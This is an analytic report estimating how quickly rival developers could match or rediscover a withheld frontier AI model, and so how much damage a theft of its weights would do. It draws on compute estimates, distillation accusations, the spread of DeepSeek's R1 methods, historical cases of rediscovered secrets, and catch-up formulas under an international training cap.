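Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10^25 arithmetic operations to train V4-Pro, which came out in April 2026. Its figures for several American models are speculative, but they suggest that GPT-5 took about seven times as many operations as V4-Pro, and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, about fifty times as many. Even GPT-4, from 2023, took roughly twice as many. V4-Pro itself used about three times as much computing as DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024.

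So far a shortage of computing hasn't stopped Chinese developers from reaching scores similar to a frontier model's within a year. Six and a half months after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on the index, although Moonshot had trained it with little more than a hundredth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. A follower can use better methods than the leader had and can sometimes train on the leader's outputs, so it doesn't have to spend as much. Its model can also cost less to run. On the hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

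This is good evidence that followers can match many benchmark scores cheaply, but weaker evidence that they can match the most advanced abilities. Kimi K3 did poorly on ExploitBench although it completed The Last Ones, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may help explain the difference. Computing power also matters after training. AISI found that the best models got further into the range as it let them process more text, up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and expected them to improve beyond that. A developer with few chips could match a model's weights and still get weaker results from them.

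The effect of the export controls is hard to isolate. A small training run doesn't prove that a developer was short of chips. OpenAI, which isn't subject to the controls, trained its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with about half the computing used for V4-Pro. Epoch AI's table has no training figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6, so it can't show whether the gap in computing has widened since the summer of 2025. In Gan's mathematical model, described earlier, having less computing than the leader nearly triples a follower's catch-up time, but that is a calculation and not a measured effect of the controls.

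Leads could also grow if frontier models greatly speed up the research behind their successors, as Agent-2 does in *AI 2027*. Mythos Preview provides little evidence of this so far. Anthropic attributed the model's above-trend gains to other causes, but was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### Plausible catch-up times

The evidence supports rough ranges for how quickly different thieves would catch up. These ranges depend heavily on how unusual the withheld model is, and they assume that rivals keep working at about their recent pace.

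| Possible thief | Ordinary frontier model | Model far ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American rival | 2 weeks to 4 months | 4 to 12 months |
| Follower, such as a leading Chinese developer | 4 to 10 months | 7 to 20 months |
| Actor unable to train frontier models | 4 to 10 months if a follower publishes an equal; otherwise years | 7 to 20 months if a follower publishes an equal; otherwise years |

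For a leading rival, the lower range comes from the index results since August 2025. The upper range runs from GPT-5.5's estimated lag behind Mythos Preview to the one year rivals took to clearly surpass GPT-4. The upper range is based on only two cases, so the next case could easily fall outside it.

The follower's range for an ordinary model combines the open-weight lags with the eight months that Chinese developers took to pass GPT-5's score. A 12-month catch-up time therefore seems reasonable for a follower trying to match a withheld model that is well ahead, but too long for an ordinary model. With R = 0 and the theft hazard used earlier, the expected loss is about five times as large for a 14-month catch-up time as for a 6-month one.

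A criminal gang or a small state can't train a frontier model but can download one, so it catches up when somebody publishes a model as capable as the withheld one. That could happen much sooner than the 60 months we assumed for the slower thief in the last section. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights even though AISI and CAISI had found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But followers don't publish every model. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a paid service, and a government might stop a company from publishing a model with dangerous abilities.

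If nobody publishes an equally capable model, such an actor has to wait until it can afford to train one. By the estimate used earlier, the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by about three quarters each year. An actor that can spend a tenth of what the leader spent would therefore wait about 20 months, and one that can spend a hundredth would wait more than three years. Both would also need engineers who know how to train such a model, and finding them could take longer than finding the money.

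## How do research ideas reach rivals without the weights?

Rivals catch up with a leading AI developer partly by learning from it. They read its papers, hire its former employees, and train their own models on its models' answers. Its products also show them what is possible. The catch-up times in the last section come from a period when rivals could do all of this. Withholding a model takes some of this help away, so those times may underestimate how long rivals would need to catch up during a long hold, especially if the developer also stops publishing.

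### Papers, staff and news

A paper can describe a method in enough detail for others to use it, and researchers often publish their code as well. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, spread this way after Google researchers published it in 2017.

A company can stop publishing its research, but it has less control over whether its researchers leave. A researcher who moves to a competitor knows which experiments failed and which settings mattered, and papers often leave both out. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor, although trade secret law still applies to what they take with them. The effect of these moves is hard to measure because a new employer has little reason to disclose what a recruit brought.

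News that an idea works can save a rival a lot of time, even without any details. Suppose a laboratory has ten research directions that look equally promising, only one of them works, and each takes three months to test. Testing them one at a time takes 16.5 months on average, whereas a laboratory that knows which one works needs three. Real announcements are usually vaguer, but narrowing the ten directions to two still cuts the average to 4.5 months, so a hint can save nearly as much time as the full answer.

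### From o1-preview to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The company said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It also said results improved when the model had more time to think. But it didn't publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

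DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, on 20 January 2025, just over four months later. It published the weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) by Guo, Yang and colleagues, that explains the training. They started from DeepSeek's existing V3 model and gave it questions whose answers a computer could check. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program gave each one a reward for being correct and another for following the required format. The training algorithm then compared each answer with the others in its group:

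advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the format rewards are all equal, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones and less likely to produce ones like the others. Over 10,400 rounds, accuracy on an American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model's writing was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek added more training stages with readable examples to make R1.

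The preprint of January 2025 described this approach. A longer version, released after peer review at the journal *Nature*, also gives the main settings and the amounts of data, such as 26,000 mathematics questions and 17,000 programming problems. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". The paper names nearly 200 authors and marks five as having left the team. Even if DeepSeek had kept the method secret, many people could have taken parts of it elsewhere.

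How much o1 influenced R1 is still unclear. DeepSeek was already working on the problem in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, when it published the algorithm it later used to train R1. That algorithm is a simpler version of one that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. OpenAI's announcement may still have persuaded DeepSeek to spend more on this approach, but the paper doesn't show whether it did.

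DeepSeek may also have trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues write that they trained the base version of V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. They deny deliberately adding such answers in the final phase of that training. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation after R1 came out, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* notes that OpenAI and other American companies had not explained such accusations in detail.

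In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation officially in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They allege that DeepSeek had distilled American models since at least late 2024 to train R1 and V3, and they list twelve models it allegedly used. At least eight of these, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1, so they could only have helped with later versions. The list doesn't include o1. If the paper's account is accurate, the big improvement in mathematics came from checking answers, which doesn't require another company's model, though distillation could still have improved the starting model.

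The technique spread quickly. Moonshot described similar training for its Kimi k1.5 model in the same week that R1 came out, which suggests that at least two Chinese companies had been working on it in parallel. By June 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (2025) cited an open-source system for this kind of training, several methods for shortening the reasoning, and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B. That September, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face said in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) that researchers were applying R1's methods to existing models and to subjects beyond mathematics and coding. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since expanded to cover R1, now explains the method stage by stage.

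### Distillation campaigns

Distillation lets a follower copy some of what a model can do without learning how its developer built it. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic and other American companies forbid competitors from distilling their models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges.

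| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, data analysis, using tools and computers |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and using tools with little supervision |

For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one stage of R1's training, according to the survey, so the larger campaigns could have supplied a substantial part of a model's training data. They were also fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

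Anthropic attributed each campaign to a particular company with high confidence, using technical data about the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It concluded that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. The number of exchanges can't establish that, because it doesn't measure how much the copied answers improved the laboratories' own models. Anthropic supports restrictions on chip exports to China and presented its findings as an argument for them.

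The post includes no reply from the three companies. AFP contacted most of the companies that the American agencies named in their September accusations, and Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

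The most specific dispute is over Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included Claude's outputs, but it doesn't show how they got there, since the web also contains many of them. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who claims Moonshot was already testing K3 in April or May, too early for Fable 5 to have contributed much. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed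 to the lack of published evidence and to K3's own technical innovations.

Distillation seems to have increased since February. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises another outlet's report, puts one campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba at 151 million exchanges, about nine times the February total for all three companies.

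In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had reduced distillers' data collection by around 90 to 99%. The company concentrated on protecting Claude's written reasoning, which it considers the most valuable data for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The estimate is Anthropic's own, and distillers can still turn to other companies' models. But if it is about right, a developer can restrict distillation substantially while still selling access to its models.

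### Ideas and know-how

A rival can learn the main idea behind a model and still fail to make it work. In DeepSeek's paper, Guo and colleagues compared their training algorithm with the older one from OpenAI on a set of mathematics problems. The older algorithm has a setting called lambda, which most open-source versions fix at 0.95. At that value it did considerably worse than DeepSeek's algorithm, but at 1.0 it came close. A laboratory that had heard about reinforcement learning and tried it with the usual setting might have concluded that the idea didn't work.

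Other results are expensive to find but easy to pass on. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. The rule put too much into the model, partly because they had worked with small models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers used a lot of computing to find that developers should increase model size and data at the same rate. Anyone can apply that finding after reading a single sentence.

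Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied how much the value of a new method depends on the size of the training run. They trained small language models and measured how much computing each method saved in reaching the same performance. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM, an older design, to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If this trend held up to the size of 2023 training runs, the transformer would need about 350 times less. Most of the other methods they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and their value didn't seem to grow with scale.

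By this reconstruction, the transformer and the 2022 rule account for 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The result depends on extrapolating from models with at most 29 million parameters to training runs many thousands of times larger. The study also leaves out reasoning methods such as R1's, along with most improvements in data. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap with the transformer.

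If the pattern holds, a leaked idea is worth much more to a company with a lot of computing power than to one with little. The same estimates put the total gain from better methods at about 20 times for very small training runs and more than 3,000 times for a large run in 2023. The most valuable ideas may also look unremarkable in small experiments, so a follower with few chips could test one and wrongly discard it. News that a method has worked at full scale would then be especially useful, because the follower may not have enough chips to run that test itself.

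DeepSeek could use the idea behind reasoning models quickly because it already had most of what it needed. It had a strong base model, V3, finished the month before R1 came out, as well as its own algorithm and engineers who could run that algorithm on a large model. Guo and colleagues conclude that the essentials are hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough computing power. A rival with the same idea but no strong base model would have gained much less from it.

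### What a hold changes

A developer that withholds a model and publishes nothing about it affects these channels very differently.

| Channel | What the hold stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | New methods from the developer | Older papers, and new ones from other companies |
| Staff | Very little | Departures, possibly more of them if researchers want to work on something they can publish or release |
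| Distillation | All copying of the withheld model by people who can't query it | Distillation of older models and of competitors' models |
| News | Evidence from products and public tests | Leaks, and any results the developer announces |
| Independent work | Nothing directly | Rivals' own research |

If the leaders stop releasing new models and papers, a follower slows down by the share of its progress that depended on them. Suppose a follower is six months behind at its usual pace. If half of its progress depended on the leaders, its pace falls by half and it needs 12 months to catch up. If the share was a quarter, it needs 8 months, and if it was three quarters, it needs 24. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to close a gap of four to eight months, which implies a share of roughly half. By the earlier calculation, increasing the catch-up time from 6 months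 to 12 nearly quadruples the expected loss from theft.

Nobody has measured well how much of followers' progress is borrowed. The American agencies call distillation the core of Chinese companies' development strategy, while China's government attributes their progress to self-reliance. R1 is some evidence that a follower can make a large advance with its own algorithm and publicly available ideas. But DeepSeek did this after OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible, so we can't infer from R1 how long the advance would have taken if OpenAI had kept o1 secret. Followers can also innovate and distil at the same time, and K3 may well be the result of both.

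Anthropic's new defences may provide better evidence of how much distillation matters. If other American companies restrict distillation to a similar extent and the gap with Chinese models then widens, distillation was probably important. If the gap stays the same, followers were probably relying more on their own work or on published research. A shortage of chips could also widen the gap, so the comparison would need to account for how much computing power Chinese companies have.

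Withholding a model slows followers much less when the company's competitors keep releasing theirs. Anyone who couldn't query Mythos Preview, for example, could soon learn from GPT-5.5 instead. Outsiders could also have tried to reach Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's partners. The leading American companies rely less on copying rivals than followers do, so withholding an ordinary model would probably have little effect on how long they take to match it.

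Developers also help rivals by announcing their results. OpenAI has not released the model behind its 722 mathematics manuscripts, but the manuscripts show every rival what such a model can do. There are probably too few of them to train a comparable model on, and they contain finished proofs, not the reasoning that led to them. They help rivals mainly by showing that the research is worth funding. A developer could avoid this by keeping the model's existence secret, but governments and outside researchers would then have less warning of what such models can do.

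## What do older secrets show about rediscovery?

The evidence on how quickly AI companies match each other's models covers only a few years, but other secrets have a longer record. British intelligence kept a new kind of encryption secret, and academics reinvented it about six years later. The United States tried to keep the design of the atomic bomb from the Soviet Union, which tested its own within about four years. Hackers and spy agencies stockpile software flaws, some of which stay secret for a decade and others for only days.

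### Multiple discovery

The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in the early 1960s that it is normal for several people to make the same scientific discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Merton thought many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by others too if they hadn't heard about the result and stopped work. If he was right, a secret discovery is unlikely to stay unique for long, because other people are building on the same earlier research.

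The usual objection is that lists of simultaneous discoveries leave out the ideas that only one person found. Suppose there are 1,000 possible discoveries, and the number of independent discoverers for each varies by chance around an average of one. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such cases, about 368 would have no discoverer, 368 would have exactly one, and 264 would have two or more. A historian could make an impressive list from those 264, even though 58% of the discoveries that anyone made had only one discoverer.

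If nobody else finds a secret and its owner never reveals it, historians don't hear of it. Famous cases can therefore help explain what makes rediscovery fast or slow, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Measuring how often requires a complete set of secrets and a count of how many of them other people also found. The best such sets are collections of software flaws.

### Public-key cryptography

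In traditional encryption, the sender and the recipient must share a secret key before they can exchange encrypted messages. Public-key cryptography uses two keys. The recipient publishes one, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the other secret to decrypt it. Most security protocols in regular use on the internet rely on public-key cryptography.

James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was the first to think of public-key cryptography. His report on the possibility of such a system dates from January 1970, according to a list of references on Safari Books Online. His colleague Clifford Cocks wrote up a practical version in November 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, added reports in 1974 and 1976, according to a cryptography text from O'Reilly. In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the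 idea openly. The following year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced their own practical system, RSA. The Aperiodical, a mathematics website, describes Cocks's version as essentially the same as RSA.

Diffie and Hellman didn't know about the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ began to publish its internal papers only in December 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to parallel invention.

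GCHQ therefore kept the secret for almost 28 years, but it was ahead for only about six years on the general idea and about four on a practical system. A spy who copied Ellis's report in 1970 would have gained a long head start, but would have had no practical method for most of it. By 1978, even the whole file would have given a spy little of use beyond the fact that GCHQ had made the discoveries first.

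The idea took so long to appear partly because people thought it was impossible. *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, a history from the newsletter Pessimists Archive, quotes the view that there was "no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible". Ellis changed his mind in 1969 after he came across a secret Bell Labs paper from the 1940s. It described a way to hide a telephone conversation by adding noise to the call and then removing it. After Ellis showed that the idea could work, GCHQ needed nearly four more years to find a practical method.

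The two inventions also differed. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ didn't see its discovery as a way to distribute keys, and didn't think of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. He argues that people securing a military missed problems that were obvious to anyone securing business communications. The O'Reilly text partly contradicts this, since it reports GCHQ's claim that it had the same motivation as Diffie and Hellman. Even so, only the academics' version offered signatures.

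GCHQ's lead may also have been shorter than six years, because another agency could have made the discovery in secret. Schneier notes that outsiders still don't know whether the American National Security Agency (NSA) had invented public-key cryptography before hearing about it from the British. Similarly, a developer that watches only its rivals' public releases could fail to notice that one of them has privately matched its withheld model.

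### Stockpiled software flaws

A zero-day is a software flaw with no public fix. Spy agencies and criminals can use zero-days to break into computers whose owners install every update. A zero-day loses much of its value once the software's maker learns of it and issues a fix, so anyone who keeps a stock of them needs to know how soon others will find the same flaws.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. The exploits covered the years 2002 to 2016 and came from a private research group, called BUSBY in the study. The median share of stockpiled flaws that outsiders found and disclosed was 5.76% over a year and 0.87% over 90 days. By the end of the study, about 40% of the collection had become public, including eight flaws that BUSBY had disclosed itself.

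If the yearly rate, r, stays constant, it can be converted into a half-life, the time by which other people will have found half of the flaws:

half-life = log(0.5) / log(1 − r)

A rate of 5.76% a year gives a half-life of nearly 12 years. But Ablon and Bogart also followed 127 of the exploits individually from discovery, allowing for those that were still secret when the study ended. By this method, half of the flaws became public within 5.07 years (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 7.6 years).

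The two results differ so much partly because they measure different things. The 5.76% is a median across years, so a few years with many disclosures hardly affect it. The wider collection also includes flaws whose status the researchers couldn't determine and others that vanished when programmers rewrote the software. The five-year figure is probably the better guide to how long a particular flaw will stay secret.

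Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used a much larger sample of 2,679 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Android, and the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. They counted the flaws that at least two different parties had reported. The first version of the paper, whose abstract Schneier posted in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, put the rate at 15 to 20% within a year. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, explained that many of the duplicate reports for Chrome came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly. After they checked the records by hand, the overall rate fell to 12.7%.

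| Estimate | Rate per year | Half-life at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, median year | 5.76% | 11.7 years |
| Ablon and Bogart, individual exploits | 12.8% (implied by the half-life) | 5.1 years |
| Herr and colleagues, first version | 15 to 20% | 3.1 to 4.3 years |
| Herr and colleagues, corrected | 12.7% | 5.1 years |
| Chrome only, corrected | 10.8% | 6.1 years |
| Android only | 21.9% | 2.8 years |

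The two estimates of 5.1 years agree by coincidence, because the samples are very different. BUSBY's researchers had turned their flaws into working exploits, and Ablon and Bogart think the collection resembles what a sophisticated state might hold. Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported by anyone who found one, and many of those people hoped for a reward from the software's maker. These flaws may be easier to find. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, show that a second person reported 16.9% of the most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one grade below.

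Both studies can also miss rediscoveries. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of stockpiling worry about adversaries who find flaws and keep them secret. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only if it arrived before the maker published a fix, since people have little reason to report a flaw after that. OpenSSL's records omit one of the best-known rediscoveries. Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, after it had been in the library for years, but the records credit only Mehta.

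A constant rate of rediscovery fits the larger sample poorly. A second party had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws within a month of the first report. At that pace, the figure would have reached about 58% after a year, but it was 10.2%. Some of the slowdown must occur because the count for a flaw ends when it is fixed. Another likely reason is that other people find the easy flaws quickly. If so, a flaw that no one else has found after a year is probably harder to find than the average new one, just as a rival that hasn't caught up after a year is more likely to be a slow one.

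These half-lives come from before language models could find flaws, and they may now be too long. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) quotes Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat, who says that independent groups using language models are reporting the same flaws before anyone has announced them. Another person on the same mailing list proposed treating any flaw that a language model finds as already public. These anecdotes aren't enough to estimate a new rate, but it makes sense that people who ask similar models to search the same code will often find the same flaws.

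The half-life of a single flaw also overstates how long a rival will go without an equivalent. An attacker who wants to get into a computer can use any flaw that works, and Ablon and Bogart conclude that a serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. Similarly, a rival AI developer needs only a model that can do the same things as the withheld one, and it may be able to build that model by a different method.

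### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union needed 49 months to build its own. Many soldiers and politicians in the West had been convinced that this would take many years, according to The New York Review of Books.

Spies were helping the Soviet programme well before the American test. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, a historian says the Soviet Union probably first learned of atomic bomb projects from Britain, where it had sources in the atomic programme. It later had spies at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. The stolen material described the bomb's components and important dimensions, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995). The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Oscar Seborer, the fourth known spy on the project,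 passed on information about the design between 1944 and 1946. Historians identified him publicly more than 70 years later, so other spies may still be unknown.

According to Carnegie's summary, David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet nuclear programme, believes the stolen secrets cut "months or even years" from the work. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, wrote at the time that espionage had provided "very important guidelines for our research".

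Nobody can check how long the Soviet Union would have taken to build an atomic bomb without its spies. If they saved six months, the first Soviet test would otherwise have come 55 months after the American one, and espionage shortened that gap by 11%. If they saved two years, the gap would have been 73 months, and espionage shortened it by a third. The spies' contribution is also hard to separate from other help, because the American government published an official account of its project in August 1945.

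Even by the larger estimate, stolen designs do not account for most of the time. The Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors to turn some of it into plutonium, and build a plant to extract the plutonium. A drawing of the bomb supplied none of these. But Soviet scientists did learn from it which design had worked, so they could avoid spending years on one that might fail. A failed test would also have wasted scarce plutonium.

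The Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb unaided, but it still had good reason to steal. Until 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, and each month that spying saved ended that monopoly a month sooner. In the head-start formula, spying saved relatively few months, but each month was very valuable. A laboratory that is sure to match a withheld model eventually could have the same reason to steal it.

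### What controls the speed

Secrets are rediscovered much sooner when more people are searching. Suppose each group working on a problem has a 5% chance of solving it in any year. With one group, the secret has a half-life of about 13.5 years. With ten independent groups, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 40%, and the half-life falls to about 16 months. Few people outside the intelligence agencies were working on new forms of encryption in the early 1970s, whereas a great many look for flaws in web browsers.

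Only a handful of companies lead frontier AI, but each employs many researchers and can spend billions of dollars on the same goal. Their researchers have also read much of the same work, so they are likely to try similar things. This is probably one reason leading American companies have recently matched each other's ordinary models in months, while public-key cryptography took years to rediscover.

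Searchers also work faster when they know that success is possible. After August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work. GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret, so outsiders had no evidence that it was possible. People who look for software flaws are in between, since they know that large programs contain flaws but not where. Herr and colleagues point out that a researcher who reports several flaws in one program can draw others to search it, so later discoveries in that program aren't fully independent.

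AI companies are in a situation closer to the one after 1945. They expect more capable models because progress has been steady, and developers often announce what a withheld model can do. Even if a developer kept a model's existence secret, its rivals would still expect such a model to be possible. Secrecy would probably delay rivals longer if the model depended on a method that other researchers had dismissed, as cryptographers had dismissed Ellis's idea.

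The speed of rediscovery also depends on the type of obstacle. Once the principle behind public-key cryptography was public, a small team of academics could turn it into a working system within a year. Building an atomic bomb also required mines, reactors and factories. A frontier model needs both ideas and an industrial effort. The methods behind reasoning models reached Chinese developers within months, but a company that has every method must still obtain chips, electricity and data, and carry out the training run.

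A thief who steals a model's weights can skip the training run that produced them. Stealing the atomic bomb's design saved less work, because even with a complete set of drawings the Soviet Union still needed plutonium. Soviet espionage may have saved between a tenth and a third of the time from the first American test to the first Soviet one. A thief who copies a withheld model on the day its developer finishes it, and can run it soon afterwards, saves nearly all of the time needed to catch up.

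A model that is hard to match because of its training costs should therefore stay worth stealing for longer than one that depends on a single clever idea. A rival may know every method behind the expensive model and still be years away from building an equivalent. If the model depends on one idea, a leak of that idea could let a well-equipped rival catch up within months, and the weights would lose most of their value to that rival. A chip shortage, whatever its cause, can make theft more attractive by delaying when the rival would catch up.

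## What if the rivals have paused too?

An agreement to stop training large models can keep a stolen model valuable, just as a chip shortage can. If the main rivals all agree to pause and keep their promise, none of them will build a model equal to the withheld one, which may then stay ahead of all others for years. A theft in the third year could therefore do much of the damage that a theft in the first month would have done.

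How fast the damage falls depends on what the pause forbids. A cap on the size of training runs still lets rivals catch up through better methods, but more slowly. A pause that also restricts research could delay this almost indefinitely.

### Three kinds of pause

If one developer stops and the rest carry on, catch-up times are the same as in the open race, from a few weeks for a close American rival to well over a year for a follower facing an unusually advanced model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States alone halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they thought the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

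Under a different kind of pause, every country caps the size of training runs but research continues. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a treaty whose main provision bans developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing. This cap stops companies from building better models simply by using more chips. Unless the treaty also limits research, they can still look for methods that get more out of the computing they are allowed.

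Scher and colleagues want to restrict the research too. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building AI much smarter than humans until someone knows how to do it safely. Their draft agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Companies could train their existing models further, using at most 10^23 operations. Any run above 10^22 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods on an approved list.

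The research ban covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and better AI chips. Countries could not fund, teach or publish this research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues call the ban regrettable but necessary, because the computing needed for a given ability falls by about two thirds each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, until ordinary home computers became dangerous.

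### The catch-up time under a cap

Suppose a developer trained the withheld model with C operations, and the agreement caps new runs at F. Suppose also that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year. A rival would need C operations to match the model today, C/g after one year and C/g² after two. It can lawfully match the model once this amount falls to F, which takes

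catch-up time in years = ln(C / F) / ln(g)

If C is 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly Epoch AI's speculative figure for Grok 4, then under MIRI's cap of 10^24, better methods have to make up a factor of 500. The table shows how long that takes for several values of g, and the resulting expected loss from theft. As before, the theft hazard is 2% a month, each month of head start adds one unit of damage, and there is no residual damage.

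| Yearly improvement, g | Catch-up time | Head start from a theft after two years | Expected loss over a five-year hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.5 years | none | 2.9 units |
| 16 | 2.2 years | 3 months | 6.1 units |
| 6 | 3.5 years | 1.5 years | 13.4 units |
| 3 | 5.7 years | 3.7 years | 30.6 units |
| 1.5 | 15 years | 13 years | 112 units |

In an open race with a catch-up time of 12 months, the expected loss was 1.33 units. At g = 3, the cap multiplies that loss by about 23. The last row might describe a pause that restricts research without stopping it completely. Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue despite the ban, and small groups working with common hardware would be hard to find. If the ban worked perfectly, g would be 1 and rivals would never catch up by this route.

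The authorities can also delay catch-up by lowering the cap. The draft agreement lets its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China approve it. If each year methods improved threefold and the authorities halved the cap, the net gain would be a factor of 1.5 a year, and catching up would again take 15 years.

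Secret methods also lengthen the wait. If the developer's methods need a third of the computing its rivals' methods would need, C is effectively three times as large, which adds a year at g = 3.

A rival may also have a good model from before the pause. The cap stops it from training a new one, but it can keep using the old one and improve it within the limit of 10^23 operations. If better methods for this later stage of training turned out to be very effective, the rival might match the withheld model sooner than the formula suggests. If the rival had already caught up when the agreement began, it would gain little from stealing the withheld model, because a coordinated pause in effect preserves whatever gap existed at the start.

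A pause also delays when criminal gangs and small states catch up, even if they don't sign the agreement. If no follower may train a model as capable as the withheld one, nobody can publish one for them to download.

### How fast methods improve

The catch-up time depends heavily on g, and researchers disagree about it by more than a factor of ten.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes more than 200 evaluations, dating from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predict text. It finds that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of almost 3 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. Making up a factor of 500 takes about nine halvings, so catching up would take about six years, or between 3.7 and 10.5 years across the confidence interval.

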